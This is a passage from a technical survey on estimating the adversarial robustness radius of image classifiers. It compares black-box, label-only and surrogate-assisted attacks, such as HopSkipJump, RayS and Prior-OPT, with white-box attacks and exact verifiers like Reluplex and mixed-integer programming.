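To estimate a radius, a tester can bisect over the size of the attack, trying a smaller size after each success and a larger one after each failure. If the attack has succeeded at 16/255 and the tester wants the radius to the nearest multiple of 1/255, four more runs are enough.

Failed runs account for most of the queries. A successful run stops at the first adversarial example, while a failed run, as *Dashed Line Defense* defines it, uses the whole query budget. With a budget of 10,000 queries per run, four runs take up to 40,000 queries per image, or 40 million for a test set of 1,000 images. Andriushchenko and colleagues mostly exclude attacks that minimise the distance from their comparison because these need significantly more queries than fixed-size attacks.

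A worse problem is that a run can fail even though an adversarial example exists. Suppose that the true radius is 3/255 and the attack runs out of queries at 4/255:

| Size tried | Result | Queries (illustrative) | Range the tester keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | Success | 100 | 0 to 8/255 |
| 4/255 | Budget runs out | 10,000 | 4/255 to 8/255 |
| 6/255 | Success | 400 | 4/255 to 6/255 |
| 5/255 | Success | 2,000 | 4/255 to 5/255 |

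The tester reports 5/255, which is a valid upper bound but two thirds higher than the true radius. The lower end of the range, 4/255, looks like a lower bound but isn't one. The search never tries a smaller size after the one mistaken failure, so the error would be just as hard to notice if the radius were 1/255. A mistaken failure at 8/255 would have left an estimate above 8/255.

The tester can correct some of the error with little extra work. After a run succeeds, the tester can move the adversarial example back towards the original image and bisect along that line. This takes about ten queries and may reach a distance below the supposed lower end. The tester can also repeat failed runs with new random choices or a larger budget.

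In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) provide data on how common mistaken failures are. They ran Square Attack on ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and compared it with AutoAttack, which can use the models' gradients. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | Minimum share missed |
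|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 59% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 63% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0% | 8.9% | 68% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 67% |

The shares are minimums because AutoAttack may also miss some adversarial examples. If a tester had used these Square Attack runs as the 4/255 step of a bisection, the search would have wrongly moved to larger radii for roughly two thirds of the images whose radius is known to be 4/255 or less.

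Larger budgets may not help much. When Djilani and colleagues doubled the query budget of two other attacks on the robust ResNet-50, one attack's success rate rose from 13.8% to 14.1% and the other's from 32.7% to 37.8%. Both attacks use substitute models as well as queries, so Square Attack might respond differently. Repeating the attack may not be enough either. If each run independently missed 63% of the time, three runs would still all miss 25% of the time, and the real figure is probably higher because runs on the same difficult image are unlikely to be independent.

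### RIBA: reinforcement learning without a sequence

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes a third kind of search, called RIBA. The researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, adapted an algorithm from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. In RIBA, an action is a complete perturbation of the image. The reward is the logarithm of the highest probability of any other class minus the logarithm of the original class's probability, so it becomes positive when the label changes.

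RIBA trains two small components from scratch for each image. The actor stores a mean and a spread for every entry of the perturbation and draws random perturbations from them. The critic, a network with a single hidden layer of six units, learns to predict the reward of a perturbation. After each query, RIBA trains the critic 40 times on stored results and then adjusts the actor 120 times towards perturbations with high predicted rewards. This training uses no further queries. A separate term in the training keeps the actor from converging on one perturbation too early.

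Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack and SimBA, with up to 10,000 queries per image. They used all 9,498 CIFAR-10 test images that the ResNet-18 classified correctly, and 1,000 correctly classified images for each ImageNet model. All the limits are measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Model and limit | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
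| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.05 | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

RIBA wins clearly only on CIFAR-10. Krone and colleagues had tuned its settings on the same ResNet-18 used in that test, while its rivals ran with their published settings. On Inception-v3, Square Attack is ahead on all three measures. On ViT-B/16, a transformer network, RIBA has a lower median than Square Attack but a mean about 50% higher. Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's initial stripes work well on convolutional networks and less well on transformers.

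The query figures include only successful attacks, which favors methods that fail on difficult images. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the means on Inception-v3 to about 260 for Square Attack and 317 for RIBA.

Results on difficult images may matter more than the median for estimating a radius, because adversarial examples become rare and every image becomes difficult as bisection approaches the radius. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack averaged 2,779. This result is encouraging, but it comes from about 50 images on one model, and Krone and colleagues didn't run either attack at a series of decreasing perturbation sizes.

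They also tested RIBA on a WideResNet trained on adversarial examples, one of the top models in the RobustBench ranking. With a limit of 8/255, RIBA changed the label of 18 out of 100 images and found no upper bound on the robustness radius for the other 82. FGSM, a white-box attack that takes one step along the gradient, succeeded on 13, and PGD, which takes many such steps, also succeeded on 18. RIBA needed a median of 414 queries for its successes, compared with 50 on the ordinary network. Matching PGD without gradients is a good result, but with 100 images the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points. The test didn't include Square Attack, so it doesn't show whether RIBA is the better black-box attack on robust models.

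In further tests on 200 images, removing the logarithm from RIBA's reward raised the average from 107 queries to 579. Cutting the actor's updates from 120 to 20 per query raised the average only to 120 queries. RIBA can also send perturbations in batches. With eight per batch, it needed 24 batches, which means fewer calls to the model but about 192 queries in total.

Krone and colleagues write the attack as a Markov decision process, the standard reinforcement learning model of sequential choice, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state. But in RIBA the state is always the original image, and every episode ends after one action. They therefore remove the state from both the actor and the critic, which leaves a search for one good perturbation.

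A classifier responds to the final image, not to the order of the changes that produced it. The tree search of Wicker and colleagues and Wu and colleagues imposes an order, which creates many paths to the same image. A sequential formulation can still be useful if it helps the search find which parts of the input to change, as the tree in the speech attack did. But the success of RIBA and Square Attack suggests that, for small changes spread over a whole image, a tester can do well without ordering the changes.

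Tree search may still be useful. Krone and colleagues didn't compare RIBA with it, and the tree searches on images were mostly used to change as few pixels as possible, which is a different task from changing every pixel slightly. Choosing a few pixels or words is a combinatorial problem, in which the best second change may depend on the first. Even for that problem, a method that scores whole combinations is a natural alternative to tree search.

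### Rankings under equal budgets

*BlackboxBench*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025, compares 16 score-based attacks under the same limits. Its main comparison uses a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. Each attack can use up to 10,000 queries per image to produce any wrong label and up to 100,000 to produce a chosen one. The altered image must stay within a distance of 0.03 from the original in L-infinity or 3 in L2. The benchmark measures the success rate and the mean and median numbers of queries.

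MCG comes first overall, with PRGF close behind. Both use substitute models as well as queries. Among attacks that use only queries, Square Attack is the best random search, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, is the best gradient estimator. The order stayed much the same across five different sets of 1,000 images.

The benchmark isn't fully independent, since its senior author, Baoyuan Wu, also co-wrote some of the methods it tests, including a label-only attack and a defence that adds random noise. It is still a common reference point. For example, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) takes six score-based attacks and their settings from it.

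Attacks compared at equal query budgets can still be unequal in other respects. Substitute models give an attack information that doesn't count against its query budget, and training them can take substantial resources. In *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate black-box attacks, adding substitute models to a weaker attack was enough to overturn another paper's claim to the best performance.

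The ranking also changes on robust models. Djilani and colleagues tested 14 black-box attacks with unequal budgets, and Square Attack had the highest success rate on all the robust models in their main tables. On Swin-L it reached 8.7%, while BASES, an attack with ten ordinary substitute models, reached 1.3%. When they gave BASES robust substitutes as well, its success rate rose to 12.6%. They didn't test MCG. In *BlackboxBench*, which ran targeted attacks with 100,000 queries, MCG lost only 10% to 15% of its success rate against defended models. An auditor who doesn't know how a system was trained therefore has reason to run several attacks and keep the smallest distance any of them finds.

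### Success rates and the radius

If an attack succeeds on 60% of images at a given size, at least 60% of the images have a radius no larger than that size. The success rate doesn't show how much smaller those radii are, or anything about the remaining 40%.

Success rates at large perturbation sizes do not distinguish good attacks from one another. RIBA and Square Attack both reached 100% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255. Every radius there is therefore at most 8/255, but the success rate would be the same if every radius were 1/255. In *BlackboxBench*, the best success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 was 31% at 1/255, while at 32/255 every attack reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%.

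Success rates at several sizes are more informative, and can bound the average radius without a separate bisection for each image. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of images at 1/255, 70% at 2/255 and 100% at 4/255. The median radius is then at most 2/255, and the mean is at most (0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 4)/255 = 2.3/255.

The number of queries an attack needs is a poor measure of an image's distance from the decision boundary. *BlackboxBench* finds that images far from the boundary tend to need more queries, but the count also depends on the attack. Square Attack's median is 102 queries on ViT-B/16 and 31 on Inception-v3, which suggests that ViT-B/16 is harder to attack, but its means are 204 and 221, which suggests that ViT-B/16 is slightly easier. Neither comparison shows which model has the larger radii.

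A low success rate can also result from a defence that changes the scores without changing the labels. For example, multiplying all of a model's raw scores by the same random positive number doesn't change which is highest, but it makes the margins from successive queries hard to compare. *BlackboxBench* tests a related defence, AAA, which alters the scores to steer attacks in the wrong direction, and finds that it markedly reduces their success. The radius doesn't change as long as the labels stay the same, so a tester who suspects such a defence can search with the labels alone.

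## Experiments with access to labels only

A label-only search starts from an input that the model labels differently from the original, however far away it is, and then reduces the distance. Every input it keeps is an adversarial example, so its distance from the original is an upper bound on the radius. The tester can therefore stop at any time and still have a bound, without choosing a distance in advance. A fixed-size attack such as Square Attack requires that choice and gives no bound until it succeeds.

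On handwritten digits, the best searches make little progress after about 5,000 queries, but on ImageNet photographs the distance they find is still falling after 25,000. Even when the distance stops falling, it may be larger than the radius, because these methods improve a starting point through local changes and can settle on a boundary point that isn't the nearest.

Labels are harder to disguise than scores. Brendel and colleagues tested their Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, which hides the gradient by pushing the output probabilities towards 0 and 1. FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, failed on these networks, but the Boundary Attack still found adversarial examples. Their median L2 distance from the original images was about 8% larger than on the undefended network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. The increase on CIFAR-10 could reflect a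 larger robustness radius or a less successful search.

### A random walk along the boundary

The Boundary Attack begins with random noise, drawing new images until the model gives one a different label from the original. It then repeats two steps:

1. It adds a small random change and rescales the result so that the distance to the original stays the same.
2. If the label is still different from the original's, it moves a little towards the original and keeps the new image if that label is different too.

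In the linear example, where the score is 3a + 4b − 10 and the original input is (4, 2), the walk might reach (4, −0.6), at a distance of 2.6. The boundary in that direction is at 2.5, so the attack can move only slightly inwards. A sideways step of 10 degrees towards lower a keeps the distance at 2.6, but the boundary in the new direction is at 2.24, so the attack can move further inwards.

The attack adjusts both step sizes. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at close range, so about half of the sideways steps should still produce the different label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward steps when too many fail, and stops when their length approaches zero.

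The Boundary Attack is simple but slow. On 20 ImageNet images, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image against a ResNet-50, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The Boundary Attack is slow partly because it discards every step that restores the original label, even though such a step also shows where the boundary lies.

### HopSkipJump

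Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failed steps as well. From a point z on the boundary, their attack takes B small steps in random directions u₁, …, u_B, each of length 1, and queries the label after each one. It then computes

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(z + δu_b) · u_b

where δ is the step size and φ is +1 if the label differs from the original's and −1 if it doesn't. Steps that reach the adversarial side count as they are, and the others count in reverse. The average therefore points into the adversarial region, roughly at right angles to the boundary. This direction is called the boundary's normal. Chen and colleagues prove that the expected value of v points exactly along the normal as δ approaches zero, if the model's scores are smooth near z.

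In practice, binary search leaves z slightly on the adversarial side, so more than half of the signs are +1. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average sign φ̄ from each one:

v = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(z + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps:

1. It uses binary search to move the current adversarial example along the line to the original until it is almost on the boundary.
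2. It estimates the normal from 100√t random steps, where t is the number of the round.
3. It moves along the normal by the current distance divided by √t, and halves this move until the label is adversarial.

Suppose the search in the linear example starts from the boundary point (4, −0.5), at a distance of 2.5, and estimates the normal exactly. After one round and a binary search, the distance is 2.11. After a second round and search, it is 2.04, close to the true radius of 2.

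Estimating the normal takes most of the queries. For a 32-by-32 colour image, a binary search takes about 18 queries and the first estimate takes 100. A budget of 1,000 queries allows about five rounds, and 20,000 allows about 40.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, for two classes and a smooth boundary, a version of the method with exact gradients converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property unless the limits on pixel values interfere, but so does every other local minimum of the distance. The proof also requires step sizes that shrink faster than 1/√t, while the algorithm uses 1/√t.

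### Searching over directions

OPT, the method of Cheng and colleagues, minimises g(v), the distance to the boundary in direction v, and needs a binary search for every direction it tries. *Sign-OPT* instead turns v slightly and makes one query at distance g(v) in the new direction. If the label there differs from the original's, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise it is farther away, assuming that the line crosses it only once nearby.

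In the linear example, lowering b alone gives g = 2.5. If the direction tilts slightly to lower a as well, the point at distance 2.5 is negative, so the tilt is an improvement; if it tilts the other way, the point is positive. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random tilts, adds those that increase g, subtracts those that decrease it, and turns v in the opposite direction to the result.

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate the accuracy of this estimate in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors*. With q perpendicular random tilts in d dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients of g is about √(2q/πd) when q is much smaller than d. For 200 queries, it is 0.20 on a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.03 on a 224-by-224 one. Knowing the exact slope in all 200 directions would raise the 0.20 only to about 0.26. Near the boundary, the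 number of dimensions therefore limits accuracy more than the lack of scores does.

*RayS* (Chen, 2020) avoids estimating gradients. It measures distance in L-infinity and considers only directions in which every entry is +1 or −1, so all the pixel values move by the same amount. The L-infinity limit allows each entry to move by up to r independently, so the permitted inputs form a cube. If the score is linear, it is lowest at a corner of the cube, where each entry has moved the full distance in the direction that reduces the score. White-box attacks on neural networks also often end at corners.

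RayS starts with a search direction whose entries are all +1, then flips the signs of whole blocks, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. The blocks halve in size at each stage. Starting with large blocks is useful because neighbouring pixels often have similar gradients. In the linear example, raising both a and b never changes the label, but flipping both signs gives a distance of 1.43, the exact L-infinity radius.

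Restricting the search to corners can fail when the boundary is curved. Suppose the original input is (0, 0) and the only inputs with another label lie within 0.2 of (1, 0). The nearest is (0.8, 0), so the L-infinity radius is 0.8. None of the four diagonal directions passes through the region, so RayS would not find any input with another label.

Testing every block also takes more queries as the blocks get smaller. On a 224-by-224 colour image, completing the stages down to 4,096 blocks takes at least 8,191 queries, and each block still contains about 37 values. A search limited to 10,000 queries cannot complete the next stage, so its bound may be loose simply because the blocks are too coarse.

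RayS nevertheless exposed weaknesses that PGD, a standard white-box attack, missed. Chen reports that several defences claiming leading results had robust accuracy up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, and recommends using RayS to check for models that only appear robust.

### Better starting directions

*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries to choose between two directions by testing both at the same approximate distance instead of measuring the boundary distance in each. If only one direction gives a different label, the boundary is closer in that direction. The test works best at a distance where only one direction is likely to change the label, and one version uses the median of the distribution of boundary distances.

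ADBA and RayS both start from the all-ones direction, which is unrelated to the image. DPAttack, the method in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, constructs a more suitable starting direction without using any queries. It divides the image into small blocks and breaks each block into cosine waves of different frequencies. It then creates random noise with more energy at the frequencies that vary most across the image, and keeps only the sign of the noise at each pixel. These frequencies tend to be the ones networks are sensitive to, although the correlation is weaker or absent for some models and colour channels.

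On a ResNet-50, the average L-infinity distance to the boundary in this starting direction was 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's and 0.518 for RayS's. DPAttack then flips groups of pixels that already share a sign, instead of blocks of fixed size. This grouping reduces the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet image to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

The table shows success rates on 200 ImageNet images with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its block size for each image.

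| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

DPAttack has a large advantage at 50 queries, but it disappears by 5,000. On an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples, the same version reached 48.5% with 1,000 queries, against 45% for ADBA. With 200 images, each figure has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

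These results are for a fixed perturbation size, because DPAttack stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example within the limit. To estimate a radius, a tester would set the limit to zero and let the search use its whole budget. The published figures don't show how small the distances would become.

DPAttack's starting direction provably agrees with the signs of the gradient better than chance on average, if the image's frequencies are informative enough about the model. Flipping the sign groups also provably gives at least as much expected agreement per query as flipping fixed blocks, if gradient signs are consistent within local blocks and the starting direction is already slightly correlated with those signs.

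Another theorem, on random sign directions, guarantees a 50% chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1 to the gradient after about 1.5 × 10¹³ tries for a 32-by-32 colour image. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is about 195 and appears to be a misprint.) A direction that matched all the gradient's signs would only reproduce FGSM, which often misses closer adversarial examples. None of the theorems bounds the gap between the result and the radius.

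### Finding a direction towards a chosen class

Another problem with using sign directions in targeted searches is that most never reach the target class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, took the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, then followed the resulting direction through the legal pixel range. When the other image came from the target class, the direction reached that class 39% of the time on CIFAR-10, 12% on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 10% on ImageNet. When it came from a different class, the figures were 21%, 4% and 0.5%.

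GuidedRay starts with an image of the target class and creates many versions of it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It turns each version into a sign direction and queries one point along that direction. Once a point gets the target label, GuidedRay refines that point's direction with RayS's block flips.

Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 images per dataset with 5,000 queries each. GuidedRay and every other attack except RayS received one image of the target class. All distances are in L-infinity.

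| Dataset and model | Limit | RayS | Best other attack | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 38.9% | 69.5% (Bounce) | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 3.0% | 26.1% (Bounce) | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 0.2 | 0% | 35.5% (HopSkipJump) | 40.2% |

The limit on ImageNet is generous because it lets every colour value change by up to 51 on a scale of 0 to 255. Most of the failures on ImageNet seem to occur at the start. In a separate test with 10,000 queries per image, GuidedRay found a usable direction for only 42% of the ImageNet images. Using 30 images of the target class instead of one raised the success rate at 5,000 queries from 40.2% to 77.4%.

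GuidedRay cannot report a bound when it finds no usable direction. The tester still has one from the start, because the image of the target class is itself an adversarial example, and its distance from the original is an upper bound on the targeted radius. HopSkipJump starts from that image and can only lower this bound. A tester could therefore switch to HopSkipJump when GuidedRay finds no direction.

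Yuan and colleagues support their method, GuidedRay, with experiments but no theorem. On CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay with 5,000 queries found a small targeted perturbation for only 5.7% of images, compared with 1.3% for the best competing method.

### Help from surrogate models

The methods so far use only the target's outputs, plus a few example images in targeted searches. Other methods also use surrogate models, as transfer attacks do. Their upper bounds are still valid, but the search now depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

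Ma and colleagues add surrogates to Sign-OPT. Their method, Prior-OPT, finds the surrogate's boundary along the current direction and computes how the surrogate's margin changes there. This gives a candidate turn without querying the target. Prior-OPT then measures the target's response to that turn with a binary search, so it can give a misleading surrogate little weight. It combines the result with random tilts, for which it queries only the signs.

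They tested 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows mean L2 distances after 10,000 queries in untargeted searches.

| Target model | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT, one surrogate | Prior-OPT, two surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 4.75 | 2.16 | 1.98 |
| GC ViT | 7.19 | 5.95 | 3.75 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.90 | 9.63 | 4.90 |
| ViT | 4.57 | 5.20 | 3.61 |

A single surrogate cut the distance for ResNet-101 by more than half. For ViT, a transformer, a single ResNet-50 surrogate made the result worse, and Prior-OPT beat Sign-OPT only when it also used ConViT, a model closer in design to ViT. With five surrogates, the mean distance for Swin Transformer fell to 2.58.

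Ma and colleagues report that Prior-OPT outperforms 11 earlier methods in untargeted attacks, but it doesn't do so at every query budget. With 1,000 queries on ViT, Prior-OPT with two surrogates reached a mean distance of 26.5, while SQBA, an earlier attack that also uses a surrogate, reached 12.9.

In Prior-OPT's theory, a surrogate improves the estimated gradient of g, as measured by the expected squared cosine with the true gradient, if the surrogate's suggested direction has a cosine of more than about √(2/(πd)) with the true gradient, where d is the number of input dimensions. The comparison is with Sign-OPT's estimate. For a 32-by-32 colour image, the threshold is only 0.014. If the surrogate's cosine is 0.3, the estimate's typical cosine with 200 directions rises from 0.20 to 0.36. The theorem covers one gradient estimate and leaves out the extra binary searches, so it is compatible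 with the poor result on ViT. It also doesn't guarantee that the search reaches the smallest distance.

Surrogates can also distort comparisons between models. Under Sign-OPT, ViT and ResNet-101 look about equally robust, with distances of 4.57 and 4.75. With one surrogate, ViT's distance is more than twice ResNet-101's, probably because the surrogate resembles ResNet-101 more closely. An auditor ranking the two models with that surrogate could mistake this resemblance for a difference in robustness. The problem is likely to be worse for a closed system trained on private data, since the auditor may not have a similar model.

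A tester without a suitable pretrained model can train a surrogate on the target's answers. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, select about 300 images close to the input from a separate dataset, query the target for their labels and train a small network to reproduce them. They use gradients to attack this network and test the resulting image on the target. If the attack fails, they add the image to the training data, narrow the search to the area around it and repeat.

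Chistyakova and Pautov claim that their method is guaranteed to find an adversarial example for the target within a fixed number of rounds. The guarantee must depend on assumptions, because some inputs have no adversarial example within the preset distance. They assume that the surrogate reproduces all the recorded answers with some confidence, and that the attack on the surrogate finds an adversarial example each time. If the method fails, one of these assumptions may be false, so the failure doesn't give a lower bound on the robustness radius.

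### Distance against queries

Papers on label-only search usually plot the median distance against the number of queries. The curve typically falls steeply, then levels off. Chen and colleagues report these median L2 distances for untargeted searches on 1,000 MNIST images, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
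| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | OPT | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump's curve is nearly flat on MNIST after 5,000 queries, but on ImageNet it is still falling at 25,000, the largest budget in the study. Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of queries needed depends on the input's dimensions and the smoothness of the boundary.

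The ImageNet curve would probably fall much further with more queries. In earlier experiments by Brendel and colleagues, the Boundary Attack ran until it converged and reached a median L2 distance of about 0.12 on a ResNet-50, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is a seventh of HopSkipJump's distance after 20,000 queries. The two studies used different images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

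The distance can also fall steeply after a period of little improvement. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack's median distance fell by only 11% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by 72% between 5,000 and 20,000. HopSkipJump's median also fell by 11% between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. A tester therefore can't tell from the size of the recent improvement how much further the distance could fall.

In Ma and colleagues' targeted searches on Inception-v4, for example, Prior-OPT's mean distance with two surrogates fell by only 6% between 15,000 and 20,000 queries, from 19.2 to 18.0. A simpler version, which uses only signs even for the surrogates' suggestions, had reached 10.8 by 20,000 queries. Both versions started from the same images, so Prior-OPT's distance was still far from the minimum even though it was falling slowly.

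A search can also stop at a true local minimum. Suppose the original input is (a, b) = (0, 0) and the label changes wherever a is above 3 or b is above 2. The radius is 2. A search that starts at (5, 0) moves in to (3, 0), where the boundary is at right angles to the line from the original. Any small change of direction increases the distance to the boundary, so HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT would both stay there. More queries around that point would measure the same part of the boundary more precisely without revealing the closer part at b = 2.

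The result therefore depends on the starting point. Chen and colleagues warn that starting from an arbitrary image of the target class may lead HopSkipJump into a bad local minimum. The better starting point can also change with the number of queries. In Ma and colleagues' untargeted tests on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a mean distance of 12.2 after 2,000 queries when it started from an attack on the surrogate, and 18.1 when it started from a random direction. After 10,000 queries, the random start had the smaller mean distance, at 4.0 against 4.5.

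The set-up can matter as much as the choice of attack. In Chen and colleagues' test on ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it found adversarial examples within 0.05 for at least half of the images. The comparison with DPAttack also used a ResNet-50, but there HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images with the same distance limit and query budget. The images, model weights or starting points may account for the difference, but a single published curve is not a reliable guide to how the same attack will perform elsewhere.

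Testers can reduce dependence on the starting point by running the search several times and keeping the smallest distance. Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image and found that it ended at two minima with similar distances. The similar distances are reassuring for that image, but ten random starts could all miss a small adversarial region that is closer than either minimum.

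## Checks against white-box attacks and exact verification

An upper bound from queries may be just above the radius or many times larger, and the queries alone can't show which. A tester who also has the weights can check how close it is. White-box attacks usually find closer adversarial examples, but the distances to those examples are still only upper bounds. Exact verifiers compute the radius itself, but they often run out of time on larger networks.

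Where researchers have computed exact radii, the best white-box attacks come within about 10% of them on average, and several attacks combined come within 5%. Estimates from query-only searches range from almost exact to more than 100 times the exact radius, depending on the model and the norm. Most of the query-only evidence comes from tree ensembles, because random noise is the only query-only method in the tests against exact radii on neural networks.

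### How exact verifiers work

Exact verifiers use the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. If we know which ReLUs are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the nearest input with a different label is an easy optimisation problem. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns, which can be as high as 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, for a network with 72 ReLUs.

Reluplex, a satisfiability-based solver, checks whether any input within a given distance of the original has a different label. It returns either such an input or a proof that none exists. A tester can therefore bisect over the distance, as with a fixed-size attack, but the proofs make the lower end of the interval a true lower bound on the robustness radius.

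Mixed-integer programming can minimise the distance directly. Suppose that a ReLU has input z, somewhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output y. The program adds a variable s that can only be 0 or 1, with these constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s, y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

If s is 1, they force y to equal z, and if s is 0, they force y to be 0. A ReLU that stays on or stays off throughout the search region needs no such variable, which is why small distances are easier to verify than large ones.

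Branch and bound starts with a looser problem, in which each undecided ReLU can take any value in the triangle between its bent line and the straight line joining that line's end points. Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1, and the score is 0.4 plus the first minus the second. The true score is always 0.4. But the triangles let the two neurons differ, so at z = 0 the first could be 0 and the second 0.5, giving a score of −0.1. The verifier then splits the problem into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0. Both neurons are linear in each half, so the calculated score is 0.4 in both, which completes the proof.

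In the worst case, the running time of all these methods grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, so proving that it has none is coNP-complete. An adversarial example is quick to check once found, but nobody knows a similarly quick way to check that none exists.

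### The first exact comparisons

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex to measure how close the Carlini-Wagner attack comes to the minimum distortion. They trained a network with 72 hidden neurons once normally and once on adversarial examples. They tried to turn each of ten MNIST images into each of the nine other digits, which gave 90 targeted searches per setting. Each search started from the attack's result and narrowed the interval containing the minimum to 0.001.

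| Training and norm | Searches that finished | Carlini-Wagner, mean distance | Exact minimum, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

In L-infinity, the exact minimum was about 12% lower than the attack's result on average, and in many cases it was 30% or 40% lower. For the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% lower. Carlini and colleagues found that in the worst cases the gradient first led away from the nearest adversarial example and the attack ended in another local minimum. Starting again from random points near the image did not help much, but a small step towards the known minimum did. Label-only searches may have the same problem, since they usually rely on repeated random starts to avoid local minima.

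The verifier also showed that adversarial training moved adversarial examples farther away, at least for these images on this small network. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the training raised the mean minimum adversarial distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. An attack could have shown only that adversarial examples had become harder to find.

The verifier in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) was two to three orders of magnitude faster than the previous best method for finding minimum distances, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST classifier, it found an adversarial example within an L-infinity distance of 0.1 for 4.38% of the images and proved that there was none for the rest, so the classifier's robust accuracy at that distance was exactly 95.62%. This result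 doesn't give each image's radius because it covers only one preset distance.

### White-box attacks on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi later computed exact L-infinity radii on a much larger scale, for about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three network designs per dataset and trained each in three ways: normally, on adversarial examples, and on adversarial examples with a method that makes verification easier. This took about 45,000 core-hours, or a little over one core-hour for each pairing of image and network, even though the largest network had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified poorly, with at most 56% accuracy.

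They compared the exact radii with the distances that seven methods found. Six were white-box attacks. The seventh, which needs only labels, added uniform random noise to the image and used a binary search to reduce the noise level. The table shows how far each method's mean distance was above the exact mean, averaged over nine networks per dataset.

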